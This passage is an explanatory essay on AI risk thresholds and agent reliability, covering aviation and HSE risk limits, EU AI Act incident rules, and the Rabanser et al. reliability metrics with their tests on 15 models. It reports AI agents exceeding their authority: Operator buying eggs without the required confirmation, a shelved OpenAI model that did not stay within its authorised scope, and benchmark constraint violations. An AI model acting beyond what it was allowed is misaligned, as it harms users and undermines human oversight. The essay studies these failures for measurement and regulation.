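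The best-known target comes from aviation, where a catastrophic failure condition in a large aircraft must have an average probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance for large aeroplanes, AMC 25.1309, explains where the number came from. Past records showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of such accidents. The authorities wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed a probability of one in ten million per flight hour for all such faults together. They then assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally among them.

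The guidance calls the figure of a hundred arbitrary. The one-in-a-billion rate is a single failure condition's share of a budget, so applying it to an entire AI system as "the aviation standard" would be a mistake. Aviation authorities assign software a level of development rigour according to the worst failure it could contribute to, and do not ask developers to prove such a rate for their code. This leaves the same gap for learned models as IEC 61508 does.

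### Risk to one person and risk to a crowd

The same rate of fatal floods can pose different risks to different people. Individual risk is the probability that a given person dies from a given cause within a year. At the reservoir's tolerable rate, a warden who lives on the floodplain for three months a year faces a risk of about one in 400,000, while a camper who stays for two nights faces a risk of about one in 18 million.

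Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, set out widely used limits on the annual risk of death in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It considers a risk above one in 10,000 intolerable for a member of the public, and above one in 1,000 for a worker. It considers a risk below one in a million broadly acceptable. Between these limits, whoever creates the risk must reduce it as far as reasonably practicable, which means taking every further precaution unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

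Suppose, with invented figures, that a siren costs 50,000 pounds over twenty years and would halve the deaths from floods that get past the other barriers. At the tolerable rate, with forty people at risk, the expected number of deaths in twenty years is 0.008. The siren would prevent 0.004 of a death, at a cost of 12.5 million pounds per life saved. British government appraisals use a value of around 2 million, so the cost is about six times the benefit. Whether six times is "grossly" disproportionate is a matter of judgement, and the regulator expects more of those whose accidents could kill many people. At the original rate of one dangerous command every ten years, the siren would clearly be worth its cost. The duty therefore does not end when a system meets its target, but the case for the next precaution becomes weaker.

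ISO 21448, which covers driving functions that can be dangerous even when nothing has broken down, also allows other principles. Abbaspour and colleagues list a requirement that the new system be at least as good overall as the old, a "positive risk balance" in which the benefits outweigh any new risks, and a limit tied to the lowest natural death rate in the population. These can conflict with limits on individual risk. For example, an AI controller might halve deaths along the whole river by sending more water over one campsite. Its risk balance would be positive, but the warden there could still face an intolerable risk.

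None of these limits on individual risk depends on how many people die together. For that, regulators use a curve with the number of deaths, N, on one axis and the annual frequency, F, of accidents with at least N deaths on the other. Any system whose own curve crosses the limit is too dangerous. The Health and Safety Executive proposed a point on such a curve: it regards a single accident with 50 or more deaths as intolerable if it is more frequent than one in 5,000 a year. Extended in inverse proportion to the number of deaths, this would allow an accident with forty deaths about once in 4,000 years. The Dutch guideline for hazardous industrial sites is much steeper, with a limit of

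F = 0.001 / N² a year for accidents with ten or more deaths.

For forty deaths, the Dutch limit is about one in 1.6 million per year. The reservoir's limit of one in 100,000 per year would easily pass the British test but fail the Dutch one by a factor of 16. Neither country wrote its rule for AI, and dams differ from chemical plants, but the comparison shows how far two careful regulators can differ on the same number of deaths.

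The steeper curve reflects a view about large accidents. Imagine one system that kills one person every year, and another that kills 1,000 people at once, on average once every thousand years. The expected harm from each is one death a year, so someone who counts only deaths should be indifferent between them. Spending more to prevent the large accident than to prevent a thousand single deaths would then save fewer people than the same money could save elsewhere.

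The opposing view is that 1,000 deaths in one place do further damage, because they can overwhelm hospitals and end a community. A stricter limit on large accidents also protects against errors in estimating their rate, however one values deaths that happen together. After a few years of single deaths, investigators know the rate and can repair the cause. The rate of large accidents is an estimate that nobody has been able to check, and the first accident observed may already be a disaster.

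### The harms that European law names

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 lists what it protects but does not use a curve or a rate to set how rare harm must be. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* interprets each kind for systems that the Act classes as high-risk.

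| Harm in the Act | Interpretation in the draft | Possible case at the reservoir |
|---|---|---|
| Death or serious harm to health | Includes life-threatening injury, even temporary impairment, a stay in hospital and serious psychological illness | A surge injures campers |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Serious if, for example, it threatens life or basic supplies; irreversible if, for example, it requires rebuilding or contaminates water | A flood destroys the town's waterworks |
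| Infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights | Only significant interference on a large scale, such as recruitment software that excludes people by ethnicity | A linked billing system refuses water to certain neighbourhoods |
| Serious harm to property or the environment | Property that can no longer serve its purpose; environmental damage according to its extent, duration and reversibility | A surge wrecks the campsite buildings or a spawning season |

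Some serious harms fall outside these definitions. If the controller empties the lake and the town has no tap water in August, the disruption is serious but may not be irreversible, because the lake refills in autumn. Unless somebody falls ill or another class applies, the provider might not have to report it.

The draft guidance describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, and a malfunction as a failure to perform as intended or as documented. The punctual controller's scheduled release, which drowns forty people, fits neither description. But the draft also cites a definition from the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, under which any harm from the use of an AI system is an incident. A regulator would presumably choose the broader reading after forty deaths, but the final guidance could remove the doubt. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations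 Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, object that the draft assumes one system and one occurrence, which leaves out harm from several systems reacting to one another.

A provider must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it, within 10 days if someone has died, and within two if the incident has irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. Articles 9 and 15 cover what the provider must do before any harm occurs.

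Article 9 requires a risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and judge the remaining risk acceptable. The provider must also test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. Article 15 calls for an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, consistent performance over the system's life, and as much resilience as possible to errors and faults. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy.

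The Act thus requires probabilistic thresholds but does not set them. One provider could accept a fatal flood every 1,000 years, while another could accept only one every 100,000 years. This can reasonably be defended, because no single rate could suit both a dam and a program that sorts job applications. But it leaves the provider to make the first judgement about its own product. The Act gives the environment even less weight, listing harm to it among serious incidents but not among the risks that Article 9 requires providers to identify.

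### When the European rules apply

These duties are not yet in force for most high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026, partly because technical standards and national authorities were late. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the requirements apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate, such as medical devices and lifts. These dates will not move automatically if the standards are late again.

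According to the amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, a high-risk system already on the market before the rules start to apply to it is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. If the reservoir belonged to a public authority in the EU and its controller went into service in 2026, the provider might have until then.

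The controller's stated purpose could also matter. The Digital Omnibus narrows the meaning of a "safety component", a category that decides whether some systems are high-risk. Under its recitals, an AI system fulfils a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not if it is meant only to optimise performance. The dam controller would therefore have a safety function if its provider described it as a tool for flood protection, but not if the provider described the same software as a tool for saving water, although the campers would be in the same danger either way.

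Sources disagree about when the duty to report incidents begins. *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026, while *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank (Latvijas Banka), gives the two later dates. This is probably because the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, but not Article 73 itself. Until those rules apply, the reporting duty covers no systems, so in practice it begins on the central bank's dates.

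The Commission's guidance on incidents was still a draft in August 2026, according to Latvijas Banka. The Commission had published it on 26 September 2025 and invited comments until 7 November. The law firm Latham & Watkins had expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026. The draft has blanks where examples should go, including in its list of serious harms to the environment. It indicates how the Commission reads the law, but providers cannot yet treat its interpretations as settled.

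### What the technical standards add

European standards bodies are supposed to supply much of the detail that the Act omits. A provider who follows their standards will have a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume compliance unless there is evidence against it. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), draft standards on risk management, cybersecurity and quality management were open for public comment in May 2026, and most of the others were still in preparation.

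Carmakers use ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI, alongside ISO 26262. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025), ISO 26262 continues to govern the complete vehicle function and its conventional parts, while ISO/PAS 8800 covers the learned model and the AI system around it. Engineers derive safety requirements for the whole vehicle, pass some of them down to the AI system, and check whether it can meet them. If it cannot, perhaps because they have too little data on rare conditions, they change the vehicle's design or restrict where it may operate.

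Skoglund and colleagues examine an AI model that estimates the charge in an electric car's battery. A wrong estimate can lead to overcharging and, at worst, cause the battery to heat itself uncontrollably. They add a simple monitor without AI, which reads the voltage and temperature and can block the model's output. The strictest requirements can then apply to the monitor, which engineers know how to build to a high integrity level. But the model must still meet a safety requirement for any dangerous failure the monitor cannot catch, and engineers then have to show that a learned system meets that target.

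Outside the car industry, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published a technical report on functional safety and AI, ISO/IEC TR 5469, in 2024. It sorts AI technologies into three classes by how far engineers can assure their safety. Existing safety standards are enough for class I. Class II needs additional methods, such as extra testing and supervision, and nobody has identified sufficient methods for class III. The report also distinguishes AI that makes decisions inside a safety function from AI that only helps engineers to design one. It gives guidance but sets no requirements, and the two bodies began work on ISO/IEC TS 22440 to provide them. The classification is useful in practice because it lets engineers conclude that a technology cannot yet be assured, an option that a table of integrity levels does not include.

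### Risk thresholds for frontier models

The most capable general-purpose models, often called frontier models, have no fixed function to which an engineer could assign an integrity level. Their developers mostly use capability thresholds. For example, if tests show that a model can give substantial help to someone building a biological weapon, the developer must add safeguards or withhold the model. A risk threshold would instead limit the probability of the harm itself.

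Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, give the example of a rule that a model must not raise the likelihood of a given amount of economic damage from cybercrime by more than a stated number of percentage points. They consider such rules more principled than capability thresholds because the rules refer directly to the harms people want to avoid. In late 2025 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, asked developers for proof that the annual risk of losing control of their systems was no more than one in a hundred million, a limit he compared with the requirements for nuclear reactors. Converted to an hourly rate, this limit is nearly a thousand times stricter than aviation's figure for one failure condition.

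The main objection is that nobody can estimate these probabilities reliably. The risk of a cyberattack depends on how many criminals try and how well their targets defend themselves, as well as on the model. If two competent teams produce estimates that differ by a factor of a thousand, a threshold between them can't settle whether the risk is acceptable, and a developer under commercial pressure could prefer the lower estimate. Supporters can reply that capability thresholds involve the same judgement, only unstated, because whoever decides that a capability is too dangerous has already assumed something about how often it would lead to harm. Koessler and colleagues accept that the estimates are unreliable and recommend that companies use risk thresholds to choose their capability thresholds, then base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds.

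The risks allowed under separate limits also add up. If each of twenty models had an independent one in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, every developer could meet a limit of one in 1,000 while the chance of at least one catastrophe was about 2 percent a year. Aviation authorities dealt with a similar problem by setting a total acceptable risk and dividing it. Thresholds that AI companies choose for themselves are not derived from a shared total.

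OpenAI used a different basis, reliability of conduct, when it decided in September 2026 to shelve the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Reliability of conduct matters more as models become more skilled, because their unauthorised actions become more dangerous.

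Conduct is also easier to measure than the risk of a catastrophe, because testers can count how many tasks include a forbidden action. A limit on that rate would avoid much of the guesswork in a risk threshold. But someone would still have to choose the limit, because "not reliably" could mean one breach in ten tasks or one in ten thousand. Someone would also have to estimate how often a breach leads to harm, since reading a file without permission and attacking another company's servers would each count as one breach.

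### Who should set the limit

Developers know most about their systems, and OpenAI's decision shows that a company may hold back a product on its own judgement. But developers also bear the losses from delay, while much of the harm would fall on others. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets one attempt to manage this conflict inside a company. The code requires providers of general-purpose AI models to assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and giving assurance about it. This makes it harder for a warning to be left with nobody responsible for it, but it does not give anyone outside the company a say in how much risk is acceptable.

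Regulators can impose one limit on all competitors, but they depend on developers for information. The Commission's AI Office gained enforcement powers over providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. By November, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of recent safety incidents, including how many there had been and what the companies had changed, Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The newsletter also covers an open letter from three civil society organisations, joined by Russell and others. The signatories object that the most demanding obligations rest on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to verify those declarations. Without that ability,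 whether a company met a numerical limit would depend mostly on how optimistic its own estimates were.

The people exposed to a risk have the strongest claim to decide whether it is worth taking. They do not need to calculate a failure rate, which they are poorly placed to do. The campers can say whether they would accept the site with a siren, and the town can say how much flood risk it would accept for a more secure water supply. Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators should ultimately define risk thresholds. This seems right for the number itself, provided that regulators first find out what the people exposed will accept. The developer is then responsible for showing that the system meets the threshold.

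Even a sincere consultation can miss the people whose views matter most. The town gains from the reservoir and has a council to speak for it. The campers bear much of the flood risk but come from elsewhere, so few are likely to attend if the authority holds its public meeting in January.

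## Measuring how AI agents fail, not only how often

To apply a limit on dangerous failures, someone has to measure how the system fails. Developers usually test an AI agent on a fixed set of tasks, called a benchmark, and report its accuracy, which is the share of tasks it completes correctly. But two agents with the same accuracy can differ in whether each one fails on the same tasks every time and in how much damage its failures do.

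Accuracy scores can also miss failures. In early 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at the Washington Post, asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find cheap eggs for delivery. It bought some for $31.43 without asking him, although OpenAI's safeguards required confirmation before a purchase. A test that checked only whether the agent found eggs would probably have counted this as a success.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure these differences separately. They surveyed industries such as aviation, nuclear power and car making to identify four dimensions of reliability: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They measure these dimensions with twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

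They present the metrics as a working method, not a new definition of reliability. The classical definition requires an agreed meaning of failure, a known pattern of use and fixed operating conditions, and they argue that agents still lack all three. Scores on these metrics therefore cannot be converted into failures per hour or compared with a safety integrity level.

### Consistency

Suppose agent A always solves the same nine of ten tasks and always fails the tenth, while agent B solves each of the ten tasks 90 percent of the time. Both have an accuracy of 90 percent. A company using agent A can give the tenth task to a person, but with agent B any of the ten tasks may fail on any day.

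Outcome consistency measures this difference. If an agent solves a task in a fraction *p* of its runs, the variance of the outcome is p(1 − p). The variance is largest, at 1/4, when the agent succeeds half the time. Dividing by that maximum and subtracting the result from one gives

outcome consistency = 1 − 4p(1 − p), averaged over all tasks.

Agent A has a *p* of 1 or 0 on every task, so its score is 1. Agent B scores 1 − 4 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.64.

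The formula in an earlier preprint divided by p(1 − p) instead of 1/4. With five runs per task, it gives −0.25 for every task with mixed results, whether the agent succeeded once or four times. Rabanser and colleagues thank four readers for spotting the mistake.

Another way to compare the agents is by how often they would succeed five times in a row on the same task. Agent A would do so on 90 percent of tasks, while agent B would have a 59 percent chance (0.9⁵) on any task. Some developers instead report how often an agent succeeds at least once in several attempts. With five attempts, agent A would still score 90 percent but agent B would score 99.999 percent, so the agent whose failures nobody can predict would look better.

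Outcome consistency does not measure success. An agent that fails every task every time scores 1, and one that succeeds 10 percent of the time scores 0.64, the same as agent B. If an agent improves from never solving a task to solving it 90 percent of the time, its score therefore falls from 1 to 0.64, while its chance of five successes in a row rises from 0 to 59 percent.

Agents can also reach the same result by different routes. Suppose an agent running the invented reservoir reads the gauges, sounds the siren and then opens the gates. On another run, it reads the gauges but opens the gates before sounding the siren. Both runs leave the lake at the same level, but only the first warns the campers in time.

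Rabanser and colleagues use two metrics for such differences. The first compares how often each type of action occurs, and the reservoir agent scores a perfect 1 because the actions are the same. The second counts the edits needed to turn one sequence into the other, divides by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracts the result from 1. Here, turning one three-step sequence into the other takes two edits, so the score is 1 − 2/3 = 0.33.

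The last consistency metric covers resources such as time, money and calls to other software. It takes the standard deviation of each resource as a fraction of its mean, averages these fractions and applies an exponential:

resource consistency = exp(−average of standard deviation / mean).

If the standard deviation is half the mean, the score is 0.61. For most companies this variation is a budgeting issue, but in a flood, an agent that usually decides in seconds and occasionally takes an hour could act too late.

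### Robustness

Robustness compares an agent's accuracy under changed conditions with its normal accuracy:

robustness = accuracy under changed conditions / normal accuracy, up to a maximum of 1.

An agent that normally completes 80 percent of tasks, but only 60 percent when users rephrase their requests, has a prompt robustness of 0.75 (60/80). Fault robustness is the same ratio when tools time out or return errors. Environment robustness is the ratio for format changes that don't affect the meaning, such as a renamed database field or a different date format.

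The ratio compares totals, so it can stay the same even when the agent succeeds on different tasks. Suppose an agent solves eight of ten tasks in their original wording. After rephrasing, it solves the two it had failed but fails two others. Its prompt robustness is 1, although rephrasing changed the outcome of four tasks.

### Predictability

After each task, Rabanser and colleagues ask the agent to rate from 0 to 100 how confident it is that it succeeded. They sort the ratings into bands and compare the average confidence in each band with the share of tasks that succeeded. The calibration score is one minus the average gap, with more weight given to bands with more tasks.

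Discrimination is the share of all possible pairs of one success and one failure in which the success had the higher confidence rating. Random ratings would give about 0.5. A third metric, based on the Brier score, reflects both calibration and discrimination. It is one minus the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0.

Suppose two agents each succeed at 70 percent of tasks but rate themselves differently. If ties count as half, as is usual, they would score as follows.

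| Agent's confidence ratings | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 for every task | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| 95 for every success and 30 for every failure | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The agent that always states 70 percent is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings do not help a supervisor decide which tasks to check. The other agent's ratings are somewhat miscalibrated, but a supervisor who checked every task it rated below 50 percent would find every failure.

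The agent gives these ratings after it has finished, so they measure whether it recognises a failure, not whether it could have warned of one beforehand. That is often good enough for a draft letter, but too late for a gate that has already released water. Rabanser and colleagues chose this method because ordinary users cannot inspect the internal calculations of the most capable models, and a separate judge or a trained predictor would add cost.

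### Safety

The safety score starts with compliance, the share of tasks in which the agent breaks none of its stated constraints. One such constraint might be that it must check a customer's identity before opening an account. For each task with a violation, Rabanser and colleagues take the worst violation and give it a weight of 0.25 if its severity is low, 0.5 if medium and 1 if high. Then

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average weight in those tasks).

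Suppose one agent commits a full-severity violation in 1 percent of tasks, and another commits a quarter-severity violation in 4 percent. Their scores are 1 − 0.01 × 1 and 1 − 0.04 × 0.25, which both equal 0.99. An agent that destroys a customer's records in one task out of a hundred therefore looks as safe as one that makes minor mistakes in four out of a hundred.

These weights are ordinal, like the severity scores in a failure mode and effects analysis, yet the formula multiplies them. They are also capped at 1, so deleting one customer's booking and deleting the whole booking system could receive the same weight.

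Still, most safety benchmarks do not grade the severity of failures. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues reviewed 210 benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) and found that 79 percent relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguished between levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels.

Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into an overall reliability score. They leave safety out because an average would hide tail risks, and instead treat it as a hard constraint that an agent has to meet however well it does on the other dimensions. If safety made up a quarter of the score, an agent that did the worst possible damage in one task out of a hundred would lose only 0.0025, and a gain of 0.01 in robustness would offset that loss.

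A hard constraint on the combined safety score could not separate the two agents, because both score 0.99. A company would do better to set a separate limit for each level of severity. It could then reject the agent that destroys records and still accept the one that makes minor mistakes. The study reports violations at each level of severity for its customer-service tests, as well as the combined score, so a company could set such limits there.

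### Tests on 15 models

The latest version of the study, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, dating from March 2024 to May 2026.

The models worked as agents on two benchmarks. GAIA contains questions that people find fairly easy but that require an agent to browse the web, read files or combine several sources, and the study used 165 of them. In τ-bench, an agent handles customer service by talking to a simulated customer and changing records in a database. The study used 26 of the benchmark's 50 airline tasks because earlier research had found errors in the other 24, such as incorrect answer keys.

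Rabanser and colleagues had each agent attempt every task five times. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, to zero where the model allowed it. The remaining variation then came from sources such as rounding differences and server load. They also had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite each task in five ways, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users. In further runs, they changed data formats and injected faults into tool calls.

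Accuracy rose steadily over about 24 months of model releases, while the overall reliability score rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, possibly because agents can fail in more ways on the open web than with an airline's fixed set of tools.

Outcome consistency was low throughout, and agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again. They chose similar types of action from run to run but varied the order, which could lead an agent to open the reservoir's gates before sounding the siren. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can find more ways to solve a task, so their runs differ more.

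Most agents coped well with faults and format changes. Rephrasing questions caused more trouble, especially on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of a question can lead an agent to run a completely different search. Tests that use only carefully worded questions may therefore overstate how reliable agents are for real users, who word their questions less carefully.

Calibration improved in recent models, most clearly in Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Despite the improvement on τ-bench, most models' ratings there were still no better than chance at picking out the tasks that had succeeded. On GAIA, most models did modestly better than chance. Better calibration therefore doesn't guarantee better discrimination, as in the example of the agent that always states 70.

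Recent models committed clearly fewer violations on τ-bench, and severe ones were rare. The most common type was a wrong charge or refund.

The main result, that reliability improved only slightly, depends partly on how the score is calculated. Fault and environment robustness were already close to 1 for most models, so they had little room to rise. Safety improved noticeably, but the average excludes it. Outcome consistency falls when an agent goes from never solving a task to solving it most of the time. The finding that agents remain inconsistent is therefore firmer than the finding that their overall reliability has hardly improved.

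Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, likewise gives results for 15 agents on two benchmarks and lists no newer ones. The published results may therefore not apply to models released since May 2026.

### What the tests leave out

The study's two benchmarks are a narrow sample of what agents do, and neither involves machinery. The study also used only one scaffold (the software that gives a model tools and passes back the results) for each benchmark, and a different one could change the scores. Pan and colleagues cite experiments with injected network faults, which showed that reliability depends on this software as well as on the model. A buyer who uses the same model with another scaffold would need to test the combination again.

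Testing at zero temperature may also overstate the agents' consistency. Some tasks need a higher temperature for the best accuracy, and the same agent might be less consistent at that setting.

In the fault test, the software injected a fault into 20 percent of tool calls. According to the published pseudocode, it then made up to three recovery attempts, with a 30, 50 and 70 percent chance of success. All three would fail 10.5 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so a lasting fault would reach the agent in only about 2 percent of calls. The test was therefore milder than the 20 percent rate suggests, which may help to explain why nearly every model did well.

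GPT-4o also judged whether agents had committed safety violations, by reading a record of each run. Suppose that agents commit violations in 1 percent of runs, and that the judge catches all of these but also wrongly flags 2 percent of the clean runs. It would report violations in about 3 percent of runs, and about two-thirds of those reports would be false. A judge that misses violations would make agents look safer than they are. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge the problem and leave checks by human reviewers to future work.

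Even a perfect judge would give only the rate of violations on the benchmark. Yu and colleagues recommend adjusting such rates for how often each kind of request occurs in real use. In their example, the model Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8 percent of requests involving self-harm and 95.1 percent of those involving hate, but hateful requests were nearly three times as common in a collection of real conversations. After this adjustment, the model would comply with hateful requests about six times as often as with requests involving self-harm. Similarly, an airline agent that mishandles only refunds would do much more damage in a week of cancelled flights than one would expect from its benchmark score.

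For people and the environment, the most important gap is in what the study counts as severe. It limits safety to operational concerns. The judge's instructions mention data loss, security breaches, exposed personal information and excessive use of resources. They also cover other customers' personal data, so some harm to third parties counts. But they have no category for an injured bystander, a town without water or a damaged river. A user could add constraints to cover such harms, but only those that someone has foreseen.

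### Would enough capability make reliability redundant?

A model that succeeded every time would be perfectly consistent, and 100% confidence in every answer would be accurate. This suggests that developers should just keep making models more capable, and that reliability will follow.

Rabanser and colleagues answer this objection in an appendix. They accept that it holds when accuracy is perfect but think it doesn't apply in practice, because models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep designing harder ones. Until models are perfect, agents A and B can have the same accuracy but require very different precautions. A model that does well on a benchmark may also do much worse after a small change in its inputs.

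The reply about harder benchmarks is less convincing for an agent whose job stays the same. A new benchmark does not make an airline's refund rules harder to apply, so an agent could eventually handle nearly all the requests it receives correctly. Separate measures of consistency might then add little.

Measures of safety would still be useful, because accuracy on τ-bench depends on the final state of the database. An agent that changes the right booking without checking the caller's identity has completed the task. The caller may be the right person, but skipping the check could also let an impostor change the booking. Perfect accuracy rules out this kind of failure only if success is defined to exclude it, and the accuracy figure then includes much of what the separate safety score measures.

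Another objection is that some reliability metrics measure qualities that users may not want. Someone using an agent to brainstorm does not want the same list every time. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users can change the weight of a dimension or leave it out. This is reasonable if users choose before seeing the scores. Otherwise a vendor could drop whichever dimension its product did badly on.

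They also argue that agents should be more reliable the more autonomy they have. A programmer who reviews an agent's suggestions can reject the 10 percent that are wrong, but the same agent may be unacceptable when nobody reviews its work, because every mistake then takes effect.

### Recoverability and governability

Pan and colleagues adopt the same four dimensions and add two for systems that act on the outside world or keep a memory. Recoverability is whether people or the system can detect, stop, reverse or contain a failure. Governability is whether people can audit and constrain the system's decisions over time.

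The classical measures of recoverability are the mean time to detect a failure, the mean time to recover from it, and the share of attempted rollbacks that succeed. Rabanser and colleagues leave out repair time because they treat it as a property of the surrounding infrastructure. That makes sense when comparing models, but the people affected by a failure depend on the whole system. Suppose an agent opens the gate by mistake and the river takes half an hour to rise at the campsite. If the authority closes the gate in five minutes, the mistake may harm nobody, but if the gate stays open for an hour, the same mistake could kill.

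A mean recovery time can hide a rare but dangerously slow recovery. If nine recoveries take one minute each and a tenth takes two hours, the mean is about 13 minutes. That is well under the half-hour that the river takes to rise, but the campsite would have flooded during the two-hour recovery. Some harms also can't be undone, since no rollback restores a drowned camper or a spawning season's eggs. Pan and colleagues therefore also ask, under safety, what fraction of violations the system blocks before they have any effect outside it.

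Governability has no comparable number. Pan and colleagues ask whether an organisation can trace where stored information came from and carry out its obligations to delete it. This matters for an agent that keeps notes between tasks, because an old instruction can survive in a summary after someone has withdrawn the original document. The water authority could test this in a simulation by withdrawing the Saturday release schedule and deleting every copy it can trace in the agent's memory. If the agent still opens the simulated gates at six the next Saturday, the authority has missed a copy.

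## Predicting when a system will fail

If people know which tasks an AI system is likely to get wrong, they can do those tasks themselves, check the answers or prepare a fallback. If its mistakes are random, they have to check everything or accept the full error rate.

Suppose a water company uses an agent to sort 1,000 customer reports into urgent and routine, and the agent sorts 100 of them wrongly. The agent also rates its confidence in each decision, and the company passes the 200 reports with the lowest ratings to its staff. If those 200 contain 84 of the errors, the remaining 800 contain 16, an error rate of 2 percent.

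A second agent also makes 100 errors but states 90 percent confidence every time. Its ratings are perfectly calibrated, but the company has to pick its 200 reports at random, and these would contain about 20 of the errors. The other 800 would contain about 80, which is still an error rate of 10 percent.

The first agent's ratings are better than those of most real agents. They have a discrimination score of about 0.86 if the company uses them only to split the reports into two groups, whereas Rabanser and colleagues found that most models' ratings on customer-service tasks were no better than chance. Deferral also takes work, because the staff have to read 116 reports that the agent had sorted correctly. If they get 10 of their 200 reports wrong, the company still ends up with 26 errors.

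A single cut-off makes no distinction between a dripping tap and contaminated water. To allow for severity, the company could pass a report to its staff whenever

(1 − confidence) × cost of a mistake > cost of a check.

If a check costs 5 pounds and a mistake costs 100, staff should read every report with a rating below 95 percent. If a mistake costs 100,000 pounds because people drink contaminated water, the cut-off rises to 99.995 percent. The company would need a huge number of tests to show that the agent's ratings are that accurate, so its staff should read every report of possible contamination, whatever the rating.

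Rabanser and colleagues take from safety engineering the principle that a system that fails in expected ways is better than one that fails rarely but unpredictably. This is often right but too strong as a general rule. An agent that makes 50 random errors still has an error rate of 5 percent after deferral, which is worse than the first agent's 2 percent, but one that makes only 10 random errors has a rate of 1 percent. At night, when nobody is there to take the deferred reports, the first agent makes all 100 of its errors.

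### What people expect a model to get wrong

Without useful confidence ratings, people fall back on their own sense of which tasks are hard. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested how well this works with 32 language models released between 2020 and 2023, from OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and the open BLOOM families.

The models added numbers of up to 100 digits, solved anagrams, named the largest city within a given distance of another, answered science questions and carried out office tasks such as rearranging a schedule. The researchers worded each kind of task in 15 ways. They asked one group of people to estimate how likely the average person was to fail at each task, and another group to judge whether the models' answers were correct.

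People's sense of difficulty partly predicted failures, because the models did worse on harder tasks. But almost no level of difficulty was low enough for a user to stop worrying about errors. No LLaMA model reached 60 percent correct on even the easiest tasks. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard tasks and not clearly on easy ones, although it was almost perfect on the easier science questions. A user who has watched a model add 50-digit numbers correctly will not think to check its answer to 3,913 plus 92.

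The newer models also declined to answer much less often, and GPT-4 almost never declined. Suppose an old model gets 40 questions out of 100 right, avoids 40 and gets 20 wrong, while a new one gets 70 right, avoids 2 and gets 28 wrong. The new model is more useful, but it gives a user more wrong answers to catch. In the study, people often accepted wrong answers as correct. This mistake was rare enough for safe use only on easy additions and on a wider range of anagrams, where an answer is simple to check.

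Zhou and colleagues used mostly non-expert participants and left out models that use tools or sophisticated reasoning techniques. Their results are now best read as a description of earlier models. In their title, "less reliable" means that users had a harder time knowing when to distrust the larger and more instructable models, even though these models gave more correct answers and coped better with rewording.

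Newer tests give mixed results. In *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, the models answered nearly every question correctly, and their errors clustered in questions that required updating a probability with new evidence or relied on scientific knowledge that is still changing. A genetics teacher could use that pattern to decide which answers to check. Asking a second model would help less, because models from different families gave the same wrong answers to the hardest questions.

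*Beyond accuracy* found failures that are much harder to anticipate. It tested twelve models, three times each, as tools for automating medical assessment. Several made no mistakes on the runs they finished but failed completely on another. Because the job was the same each time, no one could have predicted from its difficulty which runs would fail. Neither study repeated the 2024 experiment, so they do not settle whether current models still make unexpected mistakes on easy tasks.

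### Predicting success from a task's demands

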